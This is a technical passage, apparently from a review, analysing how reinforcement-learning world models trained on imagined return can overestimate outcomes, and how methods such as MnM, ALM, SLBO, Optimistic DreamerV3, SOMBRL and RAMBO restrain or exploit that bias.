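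Eysenbach and colleagues made this change because adding the classifier term to the policy's reward hurt performance. The term lowers the reward wherever the model predicts badly, which is mostly where the agent has little experience, whereas exploration bonuses reward the agent for visiting such places. The published evidence is a plot for one task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, from a preliminary version of the method.

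The risky/safe example shows how the change can lead the policy to choose a worse action. Under the full objective, the realism penalty offsets the model's optimism, and the policy takes the safe action. The policy in MnM-approx doesn't have this correction, so in the same best model it takes the risky action, which has an imagined return of 7.43, compared with 4 for the safe action. The risky action's real return is only 2.8.

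The loss as written allows an even larger exaggeration. The model's loss uses the same value network that trains the policy, and in MnM-approx that network sums ordinary rewards where the theory has (1−γ) log r. The optimal model under this loss therefore multiplies each true probability by exp(V), which gives G a probability of 0.9995 and the risky action an imagined return of about 10. VMBPO has the same optimal model at a temperature of 1. In the robot comparison, then, neither method has the logarithm that separates them in theory.

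Large rewards also weaken the classifier term. With label smoothing, predicting an impossible next state raises the model's objective once that state's value exceeds the true state's by about 2.4. If a simulated runner receives a reward of 10 per step, its value is about 1,000 at γ = 0.99, so a value 0.25% higher is enough unless the code rescales the rewards.

### One-step rollouts and slower updates

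Several implementation choices limit where the policy uses the model's predictions and how quickly those predictions can drift. The policy trains on imagined transitions of a single step, each starting from a state the agent visited in the environment. Half of these transitions use the recorded action, and the rest use an action from the current policy. When Eysenbach and colleagues lengthened the rollouts on the drawer task, performance fell steadily.

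Short rollouts start from real states, but they don't stop flattery from accumulating. The training target for an action's value is r + γQ(s',a'), and the value at s' depends on other imagined transitions. If every prediction raises the average value of the next state by b, the total overestimate is γb/(1−γ), or 99b at γ = 0.99.

Eysenbach and colleagues add the value term to the model's loss only after 200,000 batches, because early value estimates are poor. The first 100,000 batches train only the model and classifier, and the next 100,000 also train the policy. But the delay covers little real experience. The agent collects 10,000 transitions before any training starts, and at 20 to 40 updates per environment step, the second 100,000 batches take only 2,500 to 5,000 more steps.

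When the value term is included, it uses the lower of two value estimates. If their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56 on average, which offsets some accidental overestimation. Taking the lower estimate does not remove an error that both share, and both learn from transitions generated by the same flattering model.

The policy also trains on a slowly updated copy of the model, called the target model. Each update moves the copy 0.1% of the way towards the current model, so the copy takes about 700 updates to incorporate half of a sudden change. The classifier trains on samples from both versions, which gives it time to detect a new false prediction before much of it reaches the policy. If the false prediction persists, the copy eventually produces it too.

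The baseline, an implementation of MBPO, has the same one-step rollouts, slow copy and ensemble of five networks as MnM-approx, so these features can't explain differences between the two methods. Only MnM-approx has a classifier, which needed large layers for stable learning. Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, two common ways of making such a classifier smoother, reduced performance.

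### What the robot experiments measured

MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks. On four tasks with a simulated robot claw, it beat MBPO on all four and a model-free method on two. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that a model trained against a classifier captures complicated contacts better. Two other fixes for objective mismatch, training the model to predict values and giving more weight to high-value transitions, did poorly on the one claw task where they tested them.

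None of these comparisons isolates the effect of optimism. Replacing MBPO's model loss with the new one adds the classifier and the value term together, and no experiment removes only the value term. The earlier grid ablation does not settle the question either. In that ablation, the logarithm mattered and the classifier hardly did, but MnM-approx has no logarithm and uses the classifier only in the model's loss.

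The value estimates are somewhat more informative. On both tasks shown in the appendix, MnM-approx's estimates were steadier than MBPO's, which tended to peak early and then fall. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the peak as an overestimate that later training corrected. This suggests that training the model on return does not have to produce larger errors than likelihood training, at least with the other restraints in place.

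On one claw task, all three runs trained stably, and their prediction error came close to that of a likelihood-trained model but remained higher. On the drawer task, three of five runs reached a much lower error than the likelihood-trained model, while the other two seem not to have converged. A low error suggests that a model is good overall but is weak evidence about flattery, because a mistake that moves an object towards the goal counts the same as an equal mistake in the other direction.

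Two visualisations show the direction of the model's errors. On the Pusher task, the model moved the puck towards the gripper before contact. On half-cheetah, it made the runner more likely to stay upright after tripping. Both environments are deterministic, so Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the errors to the network's limited capacity, and they think such errors may make exploration easier. They did not test this separately, and two examples cannot show how common the errors are.

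### Aligned Latent Models

Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a later algorithm by Ghugare and colleagues, has the ablation that MnM-approx lacks. ALM predicts compact codes instead of full observations. An encoder e(z|s) turns an observation s into a code z, a latent model m(z'|z,a) predicts the next code, and the policy chooses actions based on the codes. In the theory, all three are trained on the same lower bound, which uses a fixed number K of imagined steps and a value estimate for everything after them.

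The practical loss for the encoder and latent model adds up three things along a recorded sequence of actions:

- the predicted rewards of the first K steps
- the predicted value of the code reached after K steps
- minus the KL divergence from the latent model's prediction to the encoding of the observation that actually followed.

The target encoder, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, produces that encoding. The policy trains on separate imagined sequences in which it chooses the actions. Its reward includes a classifier term with a coefficient of 0.1, because the real next observation is unavailable for actions the agent did not take.

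ALM learns its reward and value networks from real transitions only. This prevents a feedback loop that can arise in MnM-approx, where a flattering prediction raises the learned values and the higher values strengthen the incentive to flatter. With K = 3 and γ = 0.99, ALM's value network covers every step after the third, and those steps have 97% of the total discounted weight.

This protection is incomplete because the latent model still determines the code at which ALM evaluates the value. In the risky/safe example, the reward network would correctly learn from real data that G is worth 10, but a model that overestimates the probability of reaching G would still make the risky action look too good. The KL and classifier terms have to prevent that error.

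#### What the ablations found

Ghugare and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Removing the KL term did the most damage. The encoder then mapped different states to the same code, and predictions along a half-cheetah run diverged after two steps instead of about 20. Removing the classifier term made learning less stable, especially on the Ant and Walker tasks. Removing the value term from the encoder's objective had little effect.

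This is the most direct evidence on whether training a model on return helps, and it suggests that optimism contributed little on these tasks. Ghugare and colleagues propose that ordinary overestimation by the value network may already encourage exploration. They list the lack of benefit as a limitation and suggest looking for tasks where an optimistic model helps. However, the test may not have removed the whole incentive, because the loss as written also includes the predicted rewards of the first K steps.

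The shared objective still seems useful for other reasons. A version of ALM that trained the encoder and latent model for likelihood performed worse. On a truncated humanoid task, ALM reached an average return of 5,306 after 200,000 steps, compared with 501 for SAC-SVG, a similar method that uses separate objectives. Since the value term mattered little, the most likely explanation is that the KL term produces codes that are easy to predict and useful for control.

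ALM also worked well with a linear classifier. This is some evidence that it is robust to classifier errors, but those errors have a limited effect on the policy when the coefficient is 0.1. The theory requires a coefficient of 1, which slowed learning on some tasks.

#### The missing logarithm

Taking the logarithm of the rewards, as the bound requires, made ALM perform much worse. Ghugare and colleagues suspect that it makes the values of different actions too similar. They restored performance by adding 10,000 to every reward and multiplying the logarithm by 10,000. For a reward of 10, this gives

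10,000 × (log 10,010 − log 10,000) ≈ 9.995,

which is almost the original reward. The multiplication also gives the log reward at least 10,000 times its theoretical weight relative to the KL term. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable transformation makes the logarithm harmless, but it does not restore the guarantee.

#### Measured value bias

Ghugare and colleagues also measured the bias in the joint objective's estimates by subtracting the real discounted return from each estimate and dividing by the average size of the real returns. The standard deviation of this bias was lower for ALM than for REDQ, a model-free method with an ensemble of value networks. They emphasise the standard deviation because overestimating every action by the same amount does not change which action looks best.

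A small standard deviation is compatible with large but uniform flattery. The standard deviation also depends on which states and actions the researchers sample, and errors at actions the policy rarely takes may barely affect it. The measurement is better evidence for ALM's choice of actions than for the accuracy of its predicted returns.

### How an encoder could flatter

A jointly trained encoder could introduce a different error by encoding the current state as a better one. ALM's loss encourages this because training adjusts the encoder to raise predicted reward and value.

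Fitting the reward network to real data limits this error. Suppose the encoder gives the bad outcome B the same code as G. The latent model can then predict that code with certainty, so the KL term is zero. The reward network at first outputs 10 for the shared code, which makes the risky action look worth 10. After training on recorded rewards, 20% of which come from G, the network outputs 2.8 and no longer exaggerates the action's value.

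The shared code still loses information. If the safe action's outcome were also given this code, and half the recorded attempts were safe, the network would output 3.4 for both actions, leaving no basis for choosing between them. The collapsed codes in ALM's KL ablation are an extreme case of this.

The KL term also limits flattery when codes stay distinct. Suppose codes lie on a line, the encoder and latent model both output normal distributions with the same fixed standard deviation σ, and predicted reward rises by g per unit of code. If the model predicts a mean code μ and the actual next code has mean μ', the KL term is (μ − μ')²/(2σ²). For a single step, the best prediction is the average next code plus σ²g, which overstates the reward by σ²g².

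In the risky/safe example, let B have code 0, G code 1 and the safe outcome code 1/3. Reward rises by 9 per unit of code. With σ = 0.1, the overestimate is 0.81 for both actions. The risky action scores 3.61 and the safe one 4.81, so the policy still correctly chooses the safe action. On raw states, by contrast, the joint objective inflates only the scores of actions with uncertain outcomes.

Ranking errors can return if rewards or values change faster in some regions than in others. A region where they change three times as fast would have nine times the overestimate. The encoder also sets the scale on which the KL term measures errors. If it halved all distances between codes while σ stayed the same, the overestimate in the example would rise from 0.81 to 3.24. ALM's loss does not directly encourage such shrinking, because no gradient passes through the target encoder.

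These calculations show a possible mechanism under simple assumptions. ALM's ablations do not test it directly, but the small effect of the value term suggests that the mechanism was weak on the tasks tested.

### SLBO and the blocked gradient

Luo and colleagues removed the incentive itself. In place of the joint maximisation in their theory, their practical algorithm, Stochastic Lower Bound Optimization (SLBO), uses

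V(π, sg(model)) − λ · prediction loss,

where sg is a stop-gradient. It leaves the value of the model's parameters unchanged in the calculation but prevents the first term from changing them. The imagined return therefore trains only the policy, and the prediction loss trains only the model. Luo and colleagues state that this implementation is "not optimism-driven".

They also acknowledge that the expression is not technically a well-defined objective. The algorithm alternates between fitting the model and improving the policy, as usual. The weight λ only scales the model's updates, so it no longer balances realism against return, and the published pseudocode omits it.

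The guarantee of steady improvement requires the joint maximisation and a limit on how far each new policy moves from the last. SLBO drops both requirements. Luo and colleagues justify dropping the limit by observing that the model was accurate in a reasonable neighbourhood of the current policy.

A model with no incentive to flatter the policy can still be wrong by accident. SLBO's model predicts a single next state, and its loss is the distance to the recorded state, summed over several steps. Suppose the state after the risky action is a single number equal to the reward. The prediction with the smallest average distance is the median, which is 1, while the real average is 2.8. If G had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2, the median would be 10 and the real average 8.2, so the model can either underestimate or overestimate the reward. Squaring the distance would give the correct average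 in both cases, but the squared loss performed significantly worse on four of the five benchmark tasks.

SLBO also alternates many small model and policy updates between batches of real data, whereas most earlier methods fitted the model once per batch and then trained the policy in it. Luo and colleagues believe that the constantly changing model makes it harder for the policy to overfit to particular errors, much as an ensemble would. SLBO trained for one million environment steps matched or beat model-free TRPO trained for eight million. These 2018 results show that SLBO could perform well without an optimistic model.

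### What current world-model agents train on

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV3 trains its world model to predict recorded rewards, whether each episode continued, and the codes of the next observations, and to reconstruct the images. The policy and value networks learn entirely from imagined sequences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise gives the policy and value networks their own losses in addition to the world-model loss.

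None of the listed terms in the model's loss gives a lower loss for predicting a better outcome than the recorded one. But imagined returns depend on the model's parameters, so the policy's gradient can reach the model even when the two have separate losses. To prevent this, the code has to block that gradient or leave those parameters out of the policy update, as the original Dreamer does.

Reconstruction also ties the encoder to what the agent observed, since a code for a different scene would reproduce the wrong image. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists KL balancing among the design choices that stabilise DreamerV3. KL balancing moves the predicted codes towards the encoded ones more strongly than the reverse, so the encoder adjusts its codes less to make them predictable.

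Dreamer 4 relies even more on prior data. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4's policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model that had learned mostly from unlabelled video. Such video contains no task rewards, so this part of the data does not train the model to favour high-reward outcomes. The agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training.

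That result is good indirect evidence that the policy did not depend on false predictions, because false successes would not produce diamonds in the real game. It does not measure the gap between imagined and real return. And because training involves no interaction, no new experience can correct an error once the policy has begun to exploit it.

#### TD-MPC2 and its successors

TD-MPC2 plans a few steps ahead in a space of learned codes and does not reconstruct observations. The loss in *TD-MPC2* (2023) has three parts, all calculated on sequences from the agent's stored experience. The first compares the predicted next code with the encoding of the real next observation, the second compares predicted and recorded rewards, and the third compares predicted values with value targets. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based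 agents for continuous control, but describes robustness and reliable deployment as open problems.

TD-MPC2 also uses a stop-gradient, but for a different purpose from SLBO's. It keeps the first part of the loss from changing the encoding of the next observation, so the encoder cannot reduce the error simply by moving the target. The loss needs no stop-gradient on imagined return because it contains no return to maximise.

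The value targets are a weaker restraint because they include the agent's own estimates of later value, which may be too high. Fitting the model and encoder to these targets can therefore spread accidental overestimation. This differs from training the model to raise value, because the loss penalizes predictions above the target as well as those below it.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) addresses value overestimation in TD-MPC2, which it attributes mainly to the policy choosing actions that the data covers poorly. It adds a constraint that draws the policy towards actions in the data. Another form of the constraint, based on KL divergence, could reduce overestimation on high-dimensional tasks but could also make training unstable. The method keeps TD-MPC2's objective for the dynamics, rewards, values and encoder, so the model's incentives do not change.

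*Dream-MPC* uses the gradient of imagined return to adjust planned actions and leaves the world model's parameters unchanged during planning. It also penalises plans on which several value networks disagree. The penalty at each predicted step is 0.01 times the average of the networks' values times their standard deviation. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 5, the planner subtracts 5 at that step.

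This penalty discourages accidental overestimates, but its strength depends on the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies predicted returns by ten and the penalty by a hundred. If the average value is negative, the formula rewards disagreement among the value networks instead of penalizing it. It also cannot detect an error that they all share.

### Restraints and the evidence for them

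The table covers the algorithms that train the model on return or derive such training in their theory. "No separate test" means that no published ablation removes only that feature.

| Restraint | Where it appears | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier term in the model's loss | MnM-approx | Unrealistic next states after recorded actions | No separate test on robots |
| Classifier term in the policy's reward | Full MnM; ALM with coefficient 0.1 | The policy's use of unrealistic transitions | Hurt MnM on drawer-opening; little effect on the random grid; essential with the coarse grid model; stabilised ALM |
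| Logarithm of the reward | Full MnM; ALM's theory | Preference for variable returns | Crucial on the random grid; a plain logarithm hurt ALM |
| One-step rollouts from recorded states | MnM-approx and its MBPO baseline | Predictions far from the data | Longer rollouts hurt on drawer-opening |
| Value term added after 200,000 batches | MnM-approx | Training on poor early value estimates | No separate test |
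| Lower of two value estimates | MnM-approx | Accidental overestimation | No separate test |
| Slowly updated copy of the model | MnM-approx and its MBPO baseline | Sudden changes in predictions | No separate test |
| Reward and value learned from real data only | ALM | Imagined returns that feed back into the value estimates | Adding imagined data to value training brought little benefit |
| KL term to a target encoder | ALM | Predicted codes that differ from real ones | Removing it did the most damage and collapsed the codes |
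| Stop-gradient on imagined return | SLBO | The model's incentive to flatter | Letting the gradient through could cause instability and did not generally help |

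## Optimism added on purpose, and correction by new data

SLBO blocks the gradient that would teach its model to flatter the policy, whereas *Optimistic World Models* deliberately adds that gradient to DreamerV3. The argument is that likelihood training also biases the model, making it underrate actions the agent has stopped trying, and that a small push towards high return can offset this. The argument depends on fresh data, because the agent can discover that it has overrated an action only by trying it.

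### Why likelihood training can be too gloomy

Suppose outcome G in the risky/safe example is worth 30 instead of 10. The risky action then returns 6.8 on average, and the safe one returns 4. An agent tries the risky action once, fits its model by maximum likelihood, and from then on takes whichever action has the higher predicted return. The first attempt has an 80% chance of giving the bad outcome B. If it does, the fitted model has q(G) = 0 and predicts a return of 1 for the risky action, so the agent never tries it again. The agent then loses an average of 2.8 per decision and doesn't collect the data that would correct the forecast. If the first attempt gives G, the model predicts a return of 30, which is far too high, but the agent repeats the action and later attempts bring the estimate down.

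New data therefore tends to correct overestimates and leave underestimates in place. In adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling a system while learning about it, this is called the closed-loop identification problem. *Optimistic World Models* traces it to the 1970s. In 1974 Mandl proved that the model converges to the truth if any two candidate models differ at every state and action, because data from any behaviour can then distinguish them. Even simple problems fail this condition. When it fails, only the forecasts for the final policy's actions are sure to be right, which is the classical result mentioned earlier that Borkar and Varaiya proved in 1979.

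The direction of the remaining error follows from three facts. The agent chose its final policy because it looked best in the model, the model is right about that policy, and no policy beats the truly best one. Together they give

imagined return of the best policy ≤ imagined return of the final policy = real return of the final policy ≤ real return of the best policy.

The final model can underrate the best policy but cannot overrate it.

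Dreamer-type agents try to avoid this trap by keeping the policy somewhat random. That works poorly when reward is rare. With four actions to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random will produce a particular sequence of ten actions about once in a million attempts.

### Reward-biased likelihood

In 1982 Kumar and Becker proposed adding a second bias that points the other way. (P. R. Kumar is also a co-author of *Optimistic World Models*.) After t transitions, their method chooses the model q that maximises

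α(t) · max over π of J(q,π) + (1/t) · Σ log q(s'|s,a),

where J(q,π) is the imagined return of policy π and the sum runs over the recorded transitions. The agent then follows the policy that is best in the chosen model. The second term is ordinary likelihood training, and the weight α(t) sets the strength of the optimism.

The effect on a single forecast is easy to calculate when data are plentiful. Suppose the policy takes the risky action and all the data come from it. The model then maximises αE_q[V] + E_p[log q], where V(x) is the value of outcome x, subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each outcome equal to a common constant λ gives αV(x) + p(x)/q(x) = λ, and therefore

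q(x) = p(x) / (λ − αV(x)),

with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Outcomes of high value have a smaller denominator and gain probability. The table applies the formula to the original example, in which G is worth 10 and the risky action's real return is 2.8.

| α | Model's q(G) | Imagined return of the risky action | Choice by ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 2.80 | safe |
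| 0.01 | 0.215 | 2.94 | safe |
| 0.067 | 0.333 | 4.00 | tie |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 4.77 | risky |
| 1 | 0.91 | 9.22 | risky |

For small α, the imagined return exceeds the real one by about α times the variance of the return (12.96 here). This gap does not depend on the number of transitions. With a constant α, more data makes the estimate of p more precise, but the model still converges to q rather than p.

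The exact method switches to the risky action only at α ≈ 0.13, a slightly higher value than the table suggests, because it chooses the policy and the model together and accounts for the likelihood lost by distorting the forecast. At α = 0.1, switching would raise the weighted return by 0.1 × (4.77 − 4) ≈ 0.08 but lower the likelihood by 0.11, so the method keeps the accurate model and the safe action. An algorithm that takes small gradient steps can miss this better solution if its policy already favours the risky action.

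The likelihood term also allows the model to assign probability to outcomes that never occurred if they appear valuable enough. In the example, an unseen outcome gains probability once its reward exceeds λ/α, which is about 15 at α = 0.1 and 103 at α = 0.01.

### The two conditions on the weight

Kumar and Becker required α(t) to approach zero while tα(t) grows without limit. They did so because multiplying the objective by t turns the likelihood term into the total log-likelihood of the data and gives the return term a weight of tα(t).

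In the earlier example, where G is worth 30 to the agent and every attempt so far was unlucky, each attempt adds a fixed amount of evidence against the risky action. This evidence stops growing when the agent stops trying. The agent tries again once tα(t) exceeds about 0.06 per unlucky attempt, because the return term then outweighs the evidence. This always happens eventually if tα(t) grows without limit. If α(t) = 0.1/t, however, tα(t) stays at 0.1, and the agent stops exploring permanently if its first two attempts are unlucky, which has a 64% chance of happening.

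The other condition limits how much the agent loses by exploring. Let G be worth 10 again, so that the safe action is best, and suppose risky attempts make up a share f of the data. The likelihood term for the risky action has weight f, so the bias in its forecast depends on α/f. Forecasts are therefore more optimistic for rarely tried actions than for familiar ones, without a separate estimate of uncertainty. With exact maximisation, the agent returns to the risky action whenever α/f rises above 0.13, which keeps f near 7.8α.

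With α fixed at 0.01, the agent keeps taking the worse action about 8% of the time and loses 0.09 per decision indefinitely. With α(t) = 0.1/√t, the share falls to about 0.8% after 10,000 decisions and 0.08% after a million, while the total number of times the agent tries the worse action rises from about 78 to 780. It therefore keeps trying that action, but less and less often. This fits the kind of convergence Kumar and Becker proved, in which the model and policy approach the true dynamics and an optimal policy on average over time, with increasingly rare departures.

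*Optimistic World Models* describes this method and the optimistic planner UCRL2 as two forms of one optimisation problem. UCRL2 maximises return subject to a limit on the misfit, while reward-biased likelihood maximises the weighted return minus the misfit. The second form suits neural networks better because gradient descent can optimise it directly, without calculating confidence intervals.

### The optimistic loss in DreamerV3

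*Optimistic World Models* adds one loss to an existing agent and leaves the architecture and the other losses unchanged. The agent generates imagined runs with its current policy, as DreamerV3 does anyway, and the new loss for each run is

−α · Σ A · log q(s'|s,a) − η · Σ H(q(·|s,a)).

The advantage A is the return from a given step minus the value network's prediction of it. Minimising the first term follows the same model gradient as before, but uses the advantage instead of the raw return to reduce noise. The loss divides A by the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, whenever that spread exceeds 1. This makes α less sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

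H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the prediction spreads over many outcomes. The second term rewards this spread because return-weighted training tends to concentrate all the probability on a few outcomes. The entropy weight η is 0.000003 for DreamerV3 and 0.0003 for STORM, an agent with a transformer-based world model. In DreamerV3 both terms act on the probabilities of the next latent code, given the network's memory of the run so far.

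The experiments use a constant α of 0.0001 for every task. Kumar and Becker's proof requires α to approach zero, so it does not apply. *Optimistic World Models* acknowledges that a constant is probably too simple and leaves a convergence proof for the gradient version to future work.

The lasting bias should be tiny where data are plentiful. If the optimistic and likelihood terms gave each transition equal weight, an outcome whose scaled value was 1 above average would become only about 0.01% more probable. Any real help with exploration would have to come mostly from transitions that are rare in the data, where the likelihood term is weak.

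Larger weights hurt performance. On a sparse-reward version of cartpole, the agent performed poorly at α = 0.1 and did not learn at all at η = 0.03. A small weight appears to avoid the instability that Luo and colleagues encountered, at least on these benchmarks. The entropy term also improved results on the cartpole task.

#### Where the Atari gain comes from

Atari100K tests agents on 26 games after about two hours of play each. The human-normalised score is 0% for random play and 100% for a human player. Optimistic DreamerV3 reached a mean of 152.7%, compared with 97.5% for DreamerV3, averaged over ten training runs per game. Recomputing the scores game by game shows that nearly all the difference comes from two games.

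| Games | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 | Share of the gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 629% | 1,425% | 55% |
| Up N Down | 219% | 817% | 42% |
| The other 24 | 70.2% | 72.0% | 3% |
| All 26 | 97.5% | 152.7% | 100% |

Of the two large gains, only the one on Up N Down reflects an improvement in the typical run. The median raw score there rose from 14,185 to 51,325. On Krull, the mean doubled from 8,320 to 16,816 but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional results raised the mean while the typical run got worse. Krull accounts for over half of the headline gain.

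The optimistic version had the higher mean on 14 games and the lower mean on 11, and the two versions tied at zero on Freeway. The STORM version shows a similar pattern. Its overall mean rose from 75.9% to 80.7%, but the mean over the 25 games other than Krull fell from 66.6% to 66.3%.

#### Tasks with sparse rewards

The case for optimism is strongest when rewards are hard to find, so sparse-reward tasks are a fairer test than the overall mean. On a sparse version of acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, the median score rose from 1.5 to 28 with state inputs and from 0 to 36 with images. The improvement is consistent, but both scores are still far below the 1,000 points an agent can earn on tasks in this suite. The average score on sparse cartpole also rose, from 664 to 747 with state inputs and from 752 to 796 with images. Most of the other control tasks changed little.

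Results on the sparse-reward Atari games are less clear. On Private Eye, the mean score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median stayed at 100, and a human scores 69,571. With 40 million samples, the optimistic agent earned nearly twice DreamerV3's return there. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with fewer samples. On Freeway, the optimistic STORM agent averaged 6.4 and the ordinary one scored 0, but the optimistic agent's median was also 0.

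The extra cost is modest. Training on one game took 138 minutes instead of 115 for DreamerV3, and 178 instead of 170 for STORM.

*Optimistic World Models* evaluates its agents by real return and does not compare it with imagined return, so the results cannot show how far the model's predictions became too favourable or whether new data later corrected them. Better scores on sparse-reward tasks fit the theory that optimism leads the agent to try neglected actions, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the extra loss terms make the imagined runs more varied.

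### Optimism in the reward instead of the model

An agent can explore optimistically while its model stays neutral. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, fit the dynamics model to data in the usual way and also estimate how uncertain it is about each state and action. The policy then maximises

r(s,a) + λ_n · ‖σ_n(s,a)‖

inside the model's average prediction. Here σ_n is the uncertainty after n episodes and λ_n is the weight of the exploration bonus. In practice, the algorithm trains several networks and measures how much their predictions disagree.

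This uncertainty comes from lack of data, not from randomness in the environment. Suppose the agent has tried the risky action n times, has seen G in a fifth of the attempts, and gets a bonus of 6/√n for trying it again. The familiar safe action gets no bonus. The risky action scores 2.8 + 6/√n, which beats 4 until the agent has made 25 attempts. The model's forecast for G stays at 0.2 throughout. A designer can remove the optimism by setting λ_n to zero and training the policy on the ordinary reward in the same model. Reward-biased likelihood puts the optimism in the model's parameters, so removing it requires retraining the model.

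Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the score including the bonus is at least the real return for every policy at once. This is an upper bound, whereas the joint objective of Eysenbach and colleagues is a lower bound. The upper bound keeps the agent from overlooking a good policy just because the data are unfavourable or missing.

It follows that regret, the total return the agent loses over N episodes compared with always using the best policy, grows at most in proportion to Γ^(3/2)·√N, where Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. For linear dynamics, Γ grows only like log N, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that a Gaussian process, a statistical model with a built-in measure of uncertainty, can represent the dynamics. The large experiments use neural networks and tune λ_n automatically, so the guarantee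 does not strictly cover them.

Planning with a bonus is also simpler than searching for the most favourable plausible model. An earlier method, H-UCRL, does this search by giving the agent extra controls that choose the next state within the uncertainty, much like UCRL2's extended actions. For a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state variables, its planner would have to choose 88 numbers at every step. On smaller problems, H-UCRL needed about three times as much computation as SOMBRL and performed worse, which Sukhija and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of its optimisation problem.

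The bonus helped most in experiments where the reward gave little guidance. Added to Dreamer, it made no difference on most image-based tasks, but it earned reward on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer earned none. When Sukhija and colleagues penalized the agent for large actions, plain Dreamer failed on two control tasks and the optimistic version got much higher returns. They also taught a radio-controlled car to drift into a parking position in 20 real attempts. The baseline succeeded in one of five training runs, and in the others it learned to stay still.

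That last failure is a clear case of the gloomy trap, since a car that stays at the start collects no data about driving. The experiments show that an optimistic agent can escape the trap without a flattering model. They do not show which kind of optimism is better, because Sukhija and colleagues did not compare SOMBRL with reward-biased likelihood.

The bonus rewards unfamiliar actions whether or not they could lead to high return, so the agent may spend time exploring things that don't help with the task. Reward-biased likelihood instead directs exploration towards outcomes that would yield high return.

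### Reusing an optimistic model for a new goal

Eysenbach and colleagues expected that a model biased towards one goal might help with similar goals but hinder exploration for different ones. When they reused their grid-world model for three new goals, the bias did no visible harm.

The choice of goals limits what the test can show about harm. The bias should do the most damage when a new goal is both hard and in a different direction from the original, and none of the three goals was both. Two required going around the same wall as the original goal. The third was less similar but much easier, so Q-learning could solve it despite a misleading model.

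A corridor example shows what could go wrong there. Suppose half of the agent's moves go as intended and the other half go left or right at random. An agent heading for a goal on the left advances by half a square per step on average. In a model that flatters a goal on the right, all the random moves could go right, which would cancel the agent's intended moves on average. Moving left is still the better action inside this model, so a perfect planner would choose correctly. But imagined runs would rarely reach the goal, so a policy trained on them would have few successes to learn from.

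### Why fixed datasets reverse the sign

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try anything new during training. If it overrates the risky action, it cannot correct the mistake before deployment. The case for optimism no longer holds, because it relies on new data correcting overestimates more readily than underestimates. Overestimates become the more dangerous error because training steers the policy toward overrated actions.

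Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training a model offline to raise imagined return can pull it away from the true dynamics and mislead the policy. As evidence, they note that an earlier method that adapts its model for return can do worse than another earlier method that keeps its model fixed. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison supports the warning only weakly. The theoretical argument is stronger, because where there are no data, nothing corrects a prediction that is too favourable.

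Offline methods therefore aim for pessimism. One approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, which is SOMBRL's bonus with the sign reversed. Another changes the model itself. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, train the model to lower the policy's return while still fitting the data. Its loss is

λ · V − E[log q(s',r|s,a)],

where V is the policy's imagined return, the average runs over recorded transitions, and the model predicts the reward r as well as the next state. Here λ is the weight on return, which was α in Kumar and Becker's method. Apart from the sign of the return term, this is reward-biased likelihood.

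RAMBO first fits the model by likelihood alone. It then alternates between improving the policy on a mixture of recorded and model-generated transitions and training the model to predict lower returns for that policy. The model's return term uses the usual gradient with its sign reversed, so next states that are better than expected become less likely. This term's weight, λ, is only 0.0003, or zero on some datasets. With a small weight, the likelihood term dominates for recorded actions and the return term dominates elsewhere, where a policy can most easily exploit a learned model.

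Reversing the sign in the earlier formula gives q(x) = p(x)/(λ' + αV(x)), where λ' again makes the probabilities sum to one. At α = 0.1, q(G) falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and the imagined return of the risky action falls from 2.8 to 2.0, so the policy takes the safe action. The same weight can cause a mistake when the risky action is better. If G is worth 30, the risky action's imagined return falls from 6.8 to about 2.5, and the policy wrongly takes the safe action, which returns 4.

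The theory behind RAMBO evaluates a policy by its return under the worst model among those close to the likelihood fit. With high probability, the true dynamics are among these models, in which case the worst-case return cannot exceed the real return. Rigter and colleagues thus get a lower bound from a pessimistic model, while Eysenbach and colleagues get one from a flattering model and a realism penalty. In RAMBO, even the policy's ordinary imagined return is a safe estimate if the algorithm finds the worst model.

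### A limit around the likelihood model

Chen and colleagues make the limit explicit in their method, ROMBRL. The method considers only dynamics models whose KL divergence from the likelihood fit, averaged over the data, is at most ε, and picks the one that is worst for the policy.

The risky/safe example shows how such a set can serve either purpose. Suppose all the data come from the risky action and ε = 0.05. The allowed values of q(G) then run from about 0.095 to 0.344, and the imagined return runs from 1.86 to 4.09. An optimistic explorer uses the upper end and tries the risky action, while an offline method uses the lower end and takes the safe one. The right choice depends on whether the agent can learn from a mistake.

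The limit applies to an average, so it is looser for rare actions. If the risky action makes up 1% of the data and the model is exact elsewhere, the divergence for that action can reach 5 nats, which is enough to make G practically impossible. The limit does not apply to actions with no data.

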